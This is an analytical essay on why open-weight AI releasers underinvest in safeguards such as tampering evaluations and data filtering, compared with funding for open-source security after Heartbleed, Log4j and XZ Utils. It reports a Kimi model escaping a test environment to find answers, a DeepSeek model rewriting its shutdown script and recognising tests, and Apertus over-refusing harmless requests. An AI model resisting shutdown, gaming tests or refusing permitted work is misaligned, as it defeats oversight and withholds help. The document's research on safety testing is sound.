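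For a profitable release, the largest cost of a tampering evaluation may be the profit lost if a bad result stops the release. In the earlier dollar example, publishing earned the cloud company an extra $40 million a year, so an evaluation with a 10 percent chance of stopping the release would cost it an expected $4 million a year. Adopters give the company little reason to take that risk. They can read a published evaluation, but they download the same model whether or not anyone tested it.

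### Staged release and tracing

Thinking Machines Lab suggests that companies widening access in stages before publishing the weights use monitored API access, fine-tuning on their own machines and early access for vetted defenders. These stages delay publication, though a company that sells API access earns money in the meantime. A company could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own server, but the model would be slow because it would have to contact the server repeatedly as it generated text. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least of small models.

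Researchers can trace copies of a model by hiding identifying marks in its weights or output, or by comparing two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. But Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, including fine-tuning, can make marks in the output undetectable, and that mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Comparing weights also requires a copy of the suspect model, which investigators may not have.

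Cryptographic proofs of training could eventually let a company show that it left certain data out. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than bioweapons knowledge because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* uses coding as its example of an ability that is both commercially valuable and dangerous. Moonshot faced this overlap in October 2026, when it prepared to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

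According to Moonshot, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody intended it to. Moonshot says it traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

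| Model | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so a criminal who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a far more capable hacking tool.

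Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do. On its own test it succeeded, because the released model is weaker than DeepSeek's. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Because criminals can download DeepSeek's model instead, 4.8 points is a better estimate than the full 9.5 of how much hacking ability the cuts kept from the public.

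A harder test might show a larger or smaller effect. TechInformed reports that in government tests, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded in an average of 20.

Moonshot still had an excellent product after the cuts. Kimi, the company's website, lists a score of 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that at launch the model also ranked above its main open competitors on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On December 3 it still led open-weight models on the same firm's Progress Index. The cuts may still have made the model worse at ordinary coding, since the comparison with the uncut version covers only hacking.

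The announcement could also have helped Moonshot build a reputation for restraint. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connected it with growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. Constantin recalls that the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find answers online. This motive is an inference. Moonshot itself argued that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders check old code.

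The safeguard seems to have cost Moonshot little and had a modest effect. It is evidence against the simplest form of the underinvestment argument, in which releasers do nothing for outsiders unless adopters want it. But it is a weak test of the more careful form, because Moonshot seems to have given up few sales and could advertise the safeguard. Cutting the score back to K3's 33 percent would have been a much better test, since it might have removed much of the model's coding ability.

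The cuts may also be easier to reverse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start, so their models never learned the material. Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed material only from later training. Hacking exercises are also easier to find than bioweapons data, because competitions publish them.

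### Neglected or unsolved

Companies can already carry out tampering evaluations, but few releasers report doing so, so this seems the clearest case of neglect. The case is less certain for filtering biology content out of training data. Thinking Machines Lab still calls that an active research question, which is fair for models hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. But filtering takes so little computing that it is worth trying even if a company isn't sure it will work. No company can yet get durable tamper resistance or reliable tracing, however much it spends.

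| Safeguard | Cost to the releaser | Would an adopter notice? | Evidence | Neglected or unsolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out bioweapons knowledge | Under 1 percent of training compute in one study; some harmless text lost | A biology laboratory might; a bank would not | Strong for small models, but OpenAI saw little effect from halving biology data | Possibly neglected; untested at the largest scale |
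| Filtering out hacking material | Apparently low for Moonshot's partial cuts; unknown for deeper ones | Security companies might; others could read the announcement | One in-house comparison, with a modest effect | Partly unsolved, because hacking overlaps with coding |
| Training to resist tampering | Loss of knowledge and fluency when it lasts | Yes, if the model gets worse | Many outside tests, which current methods fail | Unsolved |
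| Tampering evaluation | Perhaps a few million dollars, and the risk of having to cancel a release | Only by reading the results | Reveals abilities that refusals hide, but can miss better attacks | Neglected |
| Staged release through an API | Delay, partly offset by sales of access | Yes, as a wait for the weights | Plausible, with little direct measurement | Available now; splitting a model between computers is unsolved |
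| Tracing copies | Far too much computing for proofs of training | Rarely | Common modifications can erase marks in output | Unsolved at scale |

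## What releasers report doing, and whether users reward it

If releasers neglect safety work that adopters don't notice, tampering evaluations should often be missing. Casper and colleagues looked for these evaluations in the documents published with popular open-weight models. In October 2025, they picked the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a language model that year, and took each one's most downloaded model family. They added six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They then checked which of five kinds of safeguard each developer mentioned.

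| Safeguard | Language model families that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies | 0 | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss. IBM wrote a section about training data, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote no more than three sentences. Some of these passages describe safety training late in development rather than filtering of the original data. DeepSeek, Z.ai, the Korean company LG and the academic group that made the Llada model mentioned none of the five safeguards.

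Five of the ten organisations (Alibaba, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI) also publish filters, but of these only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation. The underinvestment argument predicts this combination, because filters help sell a model and tampering evaluations mostly don't.

The image and video models also fit the argument. Deepfakes are the best-documented harm that open models do to outsiders, yet among the developers in the sample, only Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, mentioned filtering data for safety. Neither wrote more than three sentences about it. But the sample consists of models that people already misuse, so it may look worse than the field as a whole.

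Casper and colleagues stress that a company may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. A company may also have left a safeguard out because it doesn't work well enough yet.

### Tests of newer models

At least one commercial releaser has since done much more. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations access to Inkling before it published the weights in July 2026. Scale AI tried to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines' own tests covered 17 languages and paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar.

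Thinking Machines also ran its fine-tuning study, and NVIDIA, which hosts Inkling, lists tests on versions of the model with refusals suppressed. In judging the marginal risk, Thinking Machines considered the model's raw ability and whether its handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Thinking Machines had an unusual commercial reason to find out. Customers fine-tune models on its servers through Tinker, so tampering could happen there, where investigators could trace it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the company probably bears a larger share of the harm than one that only publishes weights.

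DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro 0813 model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. These terms address part of Anderson's objection to tests that the seller pays for, although DeepSeek still chose the tester.

Concordia AI found the model safer than its predecessor and less capable of serious harm than the best open models in all five areas it tested, including hacking and biology. But attacks that adapted to the model's defenses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails running outside the model improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points. In tests where the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia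 AI urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of recognising the test.

Someone who uses DeepSeek's model through a guarded API therefore gets considerably more protection than someone who downloads it and adds no guardrails. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without outside guardrails. It didn't test tampering, such as a criminal retraining the weights.

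The assessment also came too late to affect the release. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) dates the weights to August 13, about 15 weeks before Concordia AI published. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group had reported similar weaknesses in late October, including the ability of DeepSeek's latest model to disable shutdown software. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has since adopted a policy of testing some stronger models without guardrails before publishing their weights.

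The Swiss project Apertus, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, does such testing before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes making a version of every release candidate with its refusals removed. The team checked by hand whether these versions could help with weapons, hacking or child sexual abuse, and gave outside evaluators access to them. A single risk that was both likely and serious could block the release.

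| Model | Who tested it | Did they remove the refusals? | Timing | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Yes, by further training | Before release | A separate paper |
| Inkling | The company and four outside organisations | Yes, in some tests | Before release | A summary |
| Apertus 1.5 | The project and outside evaluators | Yes | Before release | A summary, with the full review on request |
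| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI | No, only the outside guardrails | Published about 15 weeks after release | A full report |

After the period that Casper and colleagues covered, Moonshot also removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. These examples show that practice has changed since 2025, but not by how much, because they are releases that attracted attention, not a random sample.

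### Open and closed models from the same company

Comparing closed and open models from the same company removes some differences in money and skill. Casper and colleagues name Google among the developers that reported in 2025 that their closed models were approaching critical risk thresholds, and cite it as a company that protects such models with training, filters and enforcement of its rules. For Gemma 3, Google's open model family, they found only a few sentences on training data and nothing on tampering.

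Gemma is much smaller than Google's leading closed model, Gemini, so a lighter assessment is reasonable. But Gemma's safety against a hostile user depends on the safeguards that Google said little about. OpenAI's tampering paper shows that a company with a profitable closed business can give an open model special attention. OpenAI published gpt-oss almost five months after Google released Gemma 3, so Google didn't have that paper to follow.

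### Do public projects do better?

If commercial motives lead developers to underinvest in some safety work, projects that don't need to sell anything should do more of it. Apertus does more of the neglected testing, and it is also far more open about its training, as is Olmo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on whether they disclosed 24 kinds of information about their original training, such as where the data came from and how the developer processed it. They took the criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades AI developers on what they disclose. The 27 releases with open weights but little else met 5.2 criteria on average. The 14 that also opened their data and code averaged 16.1, and the latest Olmo met 17. Some of the gap exists because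 publishing data and code itself meets some of the criteria. Publishing them still matters for safety because it lets outsiders check claims about data filtering.

The results are less favorable to public projects on model behavior. Xu and colleagues ran the same safety tests on Apertus and several other models. One test measured how often harmful requests succeeded, both when made directly and when disguised with human-written tricks. Another tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

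| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that succeeded (percent) | Hazardous knowledge (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | Public | 26.5 | 53.5 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Public | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Non-profit | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Alibaba | 1.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Meta | 39.2 | 57.1 |

Alibaba's model refused far more reliably than the public and non-profit models of similar size. This is consistent with Alibaba's commercial incentive to improve refusals, since it sells access to Qwen. Its model also scored lowest on knowledge of hazardous subjects, though the test can't show whether Alibaba intended that.

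The new version of Apertus scored about two points higher on a test of hazardous knowledge than the previous one. Xu and colleagues didn't try to lower the score, since the test overlaps with general ability. To prevent serious misuse, they rely mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on refusals. That is sensible for models well behind the leaders, but it would stop working if Apertus caught up.

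Apertus also became very cautious. During the last stages of training, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent on a set of requests that look dangerous but are often harmless. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so not all of the added refusals are mistakes. A company selling chatbots would still have a strong reason to fix the problem before release, but Xu and colleagues released the model anyway and list the problem as a limitation.

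Llada came from an academic group with no cloud service to promote, yet the group mentioned none of the five safeguards. This also suggests that profit isn't the only influence on what releasers report. Llada is a small research model, so the group may have seen little risk in it. Apertus may stand out less because of its public funding than because its managers made safety review a condition of release.

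### Does better documentation win downloads?

A company has more reason to document its safety work if adopters consider it when choosing models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. A model card is the page that describes a model to people who might use it, and 498 of the 500 models had one. Fields about safety appeared for 376 of the 500 (75.2 percent), but only 106 (21.2 percent) referred to an acceptable use policy.

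Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related words in each card. They found terms about information security in 288 cards and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many safety terms its card used. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety terms, while Alibaba's Qwen cards used few.

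Chae and colleagues conclude that demand doesn't drive this documentation. Their result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the sample contains only successful models. If adopters avoided every model with a poor card, most of those models would never reach the top 500, and there could still be no link between documentation and downloads among the models that did. Nearly every model has some kind of card, which might even mean that adopters insist on a minimum.

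Downloads are also a poor measure of what businesses want. A bank may download a model once and use it for a year, while a programmer's automated tests may download a small model every night. Companies that rent a model from a cloud provider may never download it from Hugging Face.

Counting words can show that a developer has raised a subject, and it lets researchers compare hundreds of cards by the same rule. But a card containing a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can score as well as one containing a report of a careful test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of such general warnings, without explaining how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards fail.

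In tests by Xu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with harmful requests far more often than Qwen3.5, even though Meta's model cards are full of safety terms. The comparison involves only two models, and Llama 3.3 is the older one, but it is enough to show that a long card is weak evidence of a safe model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends keeping evidence about a model's abilities, its resistance to attack and its developer's disclosures separate, rather than combining them in a single safety score.

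Inkling shows the opposite mismatch, since Thinking Machines did more testing than a reader would guess from the length of its model card. Willison found the card much shorter than he expects from American AI companies and its training-data documentation almost empty.

Use policies may matter even less to adopters. Alibaba has one for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the model cards, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. They also found that 61.4 percent of the 500 models had permissive licences, which usually allow any use. If a developer adds a ban on certain uses to such a licence, the licence may override it. People at least have to accept Apertus's policy before they can download the model, and its developers can use the same system to send them updates. But Apertus also has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which could override the policy.

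### What adopters can compare

Price and performance are much easier to compare than safeguards. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than other models of similar ability. It found only one American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token.

This helps to explain why poor documentation might do a developer little commercial harm. A start-up choosing a model may prefer one with a published tampering evaluation, but not if it costs twice as much or writes worse code. Most of the ten models that Mozilla lists as the most used on OpenRouter are Chinese, yet three of the four Chinese developers in the 2025 survey mentioned none of the five safeguards. Customers may have chosen those companies' models for their price and quality, in which case their choices show only that safety documents didn't matter enough to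 outweigh both.

Adopters do check things that affect their own products. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested whether it was ready to use. OnPrem.ai found that a faulty setting let the larger model invent the results of a tool it had called, and worked out how to compress the model to run on a single large chip. Infomaniak contributed code for processing images and sound more efficiently. Separate evaluators did the safety testing. The work of the 15 organisations shows that adopters will contribute skilled labor for free when they expect to benefit from the result. It doesn't prove that they were indifferent to tampering, because the project had asked them to assess readiness.

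A direct test of whether users reward safety work would offer buyers pairs of models with similar prices and abilities, and vary only the safety evidence. If a published tampering evaluation attracted more buyers, releasers would have a commercial reason to run one. Download counts can't show this, because price, quality and the developer's fame also vary between models.

### Other explanations for the gaps

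Immature methods explain very well why the 2025 survey recorded zeros for tamper-resistant training and for tracing copies. They don't explain its result for tampering evaluations, because OpenAI had already carried these out.

Staff shortages also don't convincingly explain why the largest companies would skip these tests. Apertus lists 23 people in its core team, with help from many others, and still tested versions with the refusals removed. Google, Alibaba and Microsoft could do the same. A small laboratory could run just the cheaper kind of test, which only removes the refusals.

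Some developers may have considered their models too weak to be worth testing. That is a reasonable defense for Llada and many of the small models businesses run on their own machines, but it is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1, which Casper and colleagues describe as close to the frontier.

All five American companies in the survey said something about selecting training data for safety, compared with one of the five Asian developers. Laws, local customs or the expectations of foreign customers could each explain this difference, but ten organisations are too few to show which of these matter. Nationality does little to explain the lack of tampering evaluations, because four of the five American companies didn't report one either.

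Unpublished safety work is the hardest explanation to rule out, especially for training data. DeepSeek's new policy describes strict filtering of training text, according to 程. Its earlier report on R1 mentioned no filtering for safety. The company may have started filtering after that report, or it may have been filtering all along without reporting it.

Islam and Zaman's results make it more likely that companies leave such work out of their reports, because some companies that knew how to disclose more later disclosed less. DeepSeek's score for disclosing how it trained its models fell from 6 to 3 over six releases, and Microsoft's Phi family fell from 9 to 3 after an early rise. Across the ten model families they followed, scores fell in 11 comparisons between successive releases and rose in 6. The full 2025 Transparency Index also found that disclosure declined, after improving in 2024.

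Companies may have stopped describing their training data for reasons unrelated to safety. Competitors can copy a good data recipe, and copyright owners can use a list of sources in court. A company that won't describe its data will also find it hard to explain what it removed. If so, commercial pressure would discourage companies from reporting their filtering without discouraging the filtering itself.

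Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not publishing tampering evaluations. A company can publish the result without revealing its training data, and it can withhold details that would help an attacker, as Apertus does. A good result might also reassure officials and cautious businesses, though a bad one could prevent the release.

Companies choose which results to present. DeepSeek's own report showed V4 competing with leading American models on many tests. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, found weaker performance on several that DeepSeek hadn't included, among them tests of reasoning, programming and hacking. Selective reporting is ordinary marketing and doesn't prove deception, but adopters shouldn't assume that a model would do well on tests missing from its developer's report.

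If adopters did think this way, they could put a lot of pressure on releasers to publish their test results. Suppose ten companies test their models and get results ranging from excellent to terrible. If buyers care about this, the company with the best result will publish it. Buyers will then assume that the other nine are worse on average, so the second-best company will publish too, and so on, until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Companies would therefore find it hard to withhold results when testing is cheap and buyers care about them.

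Yet nine of the ten organisations in the 2025 survey said nothing about tampering and were still among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. This suggests that most adopters weren't asking for tampering test results, which supports the underinvestment argument better than the word counts do. But adopters may not have known that such tests existed, since OpenAI's paper was only two months old at the time of the survey. Now that the evaluations of Inkling and Apertus are also public, a bank or a government department could ask every releaser for a similar evaluation before choosing a model.

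## Security in open-source code that many companies share

Open-source software has a much longer track record than tampering evaluations, which are still new. Banks, phone makers and cloud companies have built products on free code for decades, and insecure code puts their own systems and customers at risk. Their reason to pay for its security is therefore much stronger than most open-weight model adopters' reason to pay for tamper resistance. Three security failures, in 2014, 2021 and 2024, give some idea of how much they paid.

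### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that encrypts traffic between computers. To check that a connection still works, one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. From 2012, OpenSSL failed to check the stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) notes that the developers fixed the flaw surprisingly fast for such a small team.

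Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL through a foundation, wrote that it received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. *Economics of Free Software* (Yodaiken, 2014) quotes Marquess as explaining that the foundation also sold support and consulting, but never took in more than $1 million in a year. It had one full-time employee and needed about six, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

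The consulting income probably did little to improve security. Customers paid for work they wanted for themselves, such as help with a government certification test, and had no particular reason to pay for a review of code that everyone shared.

In the week after the disclosure on April 7, 2014, about 200 people donated $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. On April 24 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund with twelve corporate backers, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Five more had joined by May 29, when the Linux Foundation (2014) named the first projects to receive support: OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks accurate. The fund had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure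 Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

An even split among 17 companies comes to about $318,000 each, roughly the cost of one or two experienced engineers for a year. The companies could easily have afforded this before Heartbleed, but each could also leave the others to pay.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free component that records events in a program, such as failed logins. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, another non-profit. In July 2013 they accepted a user's feature that let Log4j look up information elsewhere while writing a record. The feature also acted on text from strangers, so if an attacker typed a specially written address into a login form and the website recorded it, Log4j could fetch a program from that address and run it.

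According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache's volunteers worked on the repair in public, as open-source developers often do, and on December 9 a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured example of an attack. Apache released the repaired version the next day, 16 days after the engineer's report. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

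The Board concluded that an expert reviewing the feature in 2013 could have found the flaw, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for such a review. One US government department later spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $3.3 million, more than half of what the industry fund had raised by the end of May 2014. The comparison relies on hindsight, since a reviewer in 2013 would have had to check many harmless features to find this one. But there was a warning in 2016, when researchers at a security conference demonstrated how attackers could use this kind of lookup to run their own code.

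Log4j was not a simple case of neglect, since Apache had clear procedures for reviewing code and an employee of Alibaba, a commercial user, found the flaw. Alibaba may have suffered for reporting it. Several news outlets reported that Chinese authorities suspended a security partnership with the company because it hadn't told them soon enough, though the Board couldn't confirm this. The damage seems to have been smaller than many experts expected. The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but many organisations don't record or report such attacks.

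### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that most versions of Linux include. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and, according to *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024), without pay. In 2022 someone using the name Jia Tan submitted an improvement. Accounts that had never appeared on the project's mailing list then began complaining that Collin updated XZ too slowly.

Collin accepted Jia Tan's help. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Google was already helping to secure XZ through a free service that tests open-source programs. Two days after the release, Jia Tan changed the service's settings so that its bug reports on XZ went to the attacker.

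In early 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in two releases of XZ, an open-source compression tool. Several versions of Linux had connected OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, to another component that used XZ, so the backdoor could have let the attacker into servers running those versions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it while investigating unusually slow logins and published a warning on March 29, before most Linux systems had installed the new releases.

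OpenSSH was among the first projects that the Core Infrastructure Initiative funded, ten years before the attack. The attacker reached it through XZ, a much less prominent program with one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. If a company that relied on XZ had paid for a second maintainer, Collin would have needed a stranger's help less, although a patient attacker could also have applied for the paid job.

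### How much work goes into security

The Linux Foundation and a Harvard research group surveyed contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS) in the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey. The nearly 1,200 respondents said they spent an average of 2.27 percent of their contribution time on security (Linux Foundation, 2020).

The exact figure is doubtful. In the Japanese edition of the full report, *FOSSコントリビューター 調査レポート (2020年度版)* (Linux Foundation, 2021), the translators note that the appendix gives 2.83 percent. Cloutier (2021), in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, could not reproduce the published number from the survey data. It is safer to say that the share was under 3 percent. The question also covered only responding to security issues, so time spent writing new code carefully would have counted under another category.

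A lack of money doesn't fully explain why contributors spend so little time on security. More than half of those who answered a question about pay received money for some of their open-source work, yet paid and unpaid contributors alike spent little time on security, and few wanted to spend more. One respondent called security work a soul-withering chore. The researchers doubted that paying contributors to focus on security would change much, except perhaps in small projects without enough people. Contributors were much keener on outside help. About two thirds said that fixes for bugs and security flaws would be among the most useful contributions, and a third said the same of free security audits.

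Later surveys suggest that maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code, now do more security work. Tidelift, which sells services for making open-source software more secure, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024. They reported spending 11 percent of their time on security, up from 4 percent in 2021 (Grams, 2024, *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security*). Part of the increase may come from changes to the survey's answer categories. Tidelift also defines security work more broadly than the Linux Foundation does, so its 11 percent isn't directly comparable with the Linux Foundation's figure of under 3 percent.

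Sixty percent of the maintainers in Tidelift's (2024) survey were unpaid. They spent 10 percent of their time on security, compared with 13 percent for paid maintainers. The difference in hours could be much larger. A paid maintainer who works 20 hours a week on a project would spend 2.6 hours on security at that rate, while a hobbyist who works five would spend half an hour. Paid maintainers were also 55 percent more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Pay may not explain the whole difference, because companies may prefer to fund projects that are already well run. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in this result.

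### What companies gain from the code

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that writing the most widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the code is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies using it. According to The Decoder, the second figure is what companies would have to spend if each one wrote its own replacement for all the open-source code it uses. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts that figure between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

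The $8.8 trillion isn't profit, and companies wouldn't spend that much if free code didn't exist. They would buy commercial products, share the cost of new ones or do without. But the 2014 fund was small even compared with the cost of writing the code, since $5.4 million is 0.13 percent of $4.15 billion. The fund was only part of what companies gave, because many also paid employees to work on open-source projects.

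Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also attribute 96 percent of the value to 5 percent of developers, or nearly 3,000 people. Paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost about $600 million, a small sum for the whole industry. But a fund that supported only the most valuable projects could miss a small program like XZ, which the attacker targeted because of what it was connected to.

Companies seem to pay for security in some shared projects. TianoCore is free code for firmware, the software that starts a computer, and many hardware companies use it. In *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (2026), respondents ranked security flaws as the most urgent kind of bug, and larger organisations reported substantial spending on security. The survey had only 13 respondents, who described their own organisations. Still, a hardware company has good reason to pay, because a flaw in its firmware could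 force it to repair products it has already sold.

### How fast developers fix flaws

Developers can still fix a flaw quickly once it is found, even if the code was neglected before. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published repair times in 2022 for the flaws it had reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. These figures favour open source, but they cover only 25 Linux flaws, and Linux has far more corporate support than XZ or Log4j.

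A published repair protects only the users who install it. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Apache had no list of users to warn, and many organisations didn't know that products they had bought contained Log4j.

Rewards for outside researchers may favour finding flaws over fixing them. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined reports from a programme that pays people to find and fix flaws. The programme paid less for fixes, and more often paid nothing, when the flaw was listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Those flaws also took longer to resolve, and 46 of 49 maintainers surveyed said this matched their experience. The flaws may be harder to fix, but the payments give researchers little reason to help.

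### Did the money last?

The Core Infrastructure Initiative continued after the publicity about Heartbleed faded, and in 2020 it became part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brought several industry projects together under the Linux Foundation. After the Log4j vulnerability, the White House held a meeting on software security in January 2022, and OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation drew up a plan that included code audits and training for developers. They estimated it would cost about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged about $30 million. OpenSSF also runs Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work on open-source projects.

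Companies therefore kept paying, and the sums they discussed grew, but the money didn't reach everyone who needed it. The Log4j flaw was introduced in 2013, before the fund existed, but nobody reported it for eight years. XZ still had a single unpaid maintainer in 2022. Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the XZ attack, maintainers faced more demands to improve security but remained largely unpaid.

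Maintenance is hard to fund partly because sponsors have little to show for it when it succeeds. A company can point to a new feature it paid for, but not to an attack that careful review prevented. Participants in a workshop described in *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) were still asking how to fund long-term maintenance whose benefits are widely spread and hard to measure.

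### When AI finds the bugs

AI has made it much cheaper to search code for flaws, but somebody still has to check each reported flaw and fix the real ones. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that companies could fill maintainers' evenings and weekends with this work. If the companies are interested mainly for marketing reasons, their interest may fade, leaving the projects still short of money. Attackers and rich companies would still have the tools, but many maintainers couldn't afford to run them.

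Suppose a company's AI sends a project 300 possible flaws, of which 50 are real. If each report takes two hours to check and each repair takes four hours to write, the work takes 800 hours, or more than a year and a half for a volunteer maintainer with ten hours a week. If the company checks the reports and writes the repairs itself, the volunteer only has to review the 50 repairs, which would take ten weeks at two hours each.

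The paper therefore proposes judging such programmes by how many repairs a project accepts per hour of its maintainers' time, rather than by how many possible flaws the AI finds per dollar. In the example, the score rises from one repair per 16 hours to one per two hours. The company also takes on most of the cost, which may be realistic for companies that depend on the code, since they benefit from the repairs.

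### From flaws in code to safeguards in weights

| | Flaw in shared code | Weak safeguard in published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Mostly adopters and their customers | Often people with no connection to the adopter |
| Do adopters want it fixed? | Nearly all do | Some do, but criminals want the safeguard gone |
| Who can fix it? | Any skilled programmer | Mainly the releaser, which has the training data and computers |
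| What happens to old copies? | Most owners want to replace them | A criminal can keep using them |

Security in shared code should be easier to fund privately than safeguards that protect only outsiders, because the companies that could pay for it also benefit from it. Those companies still paid too little before Heartbleed, which makes it less likely that companies that adopt open-weight models will voluntarily fund safeguards for outsiders.

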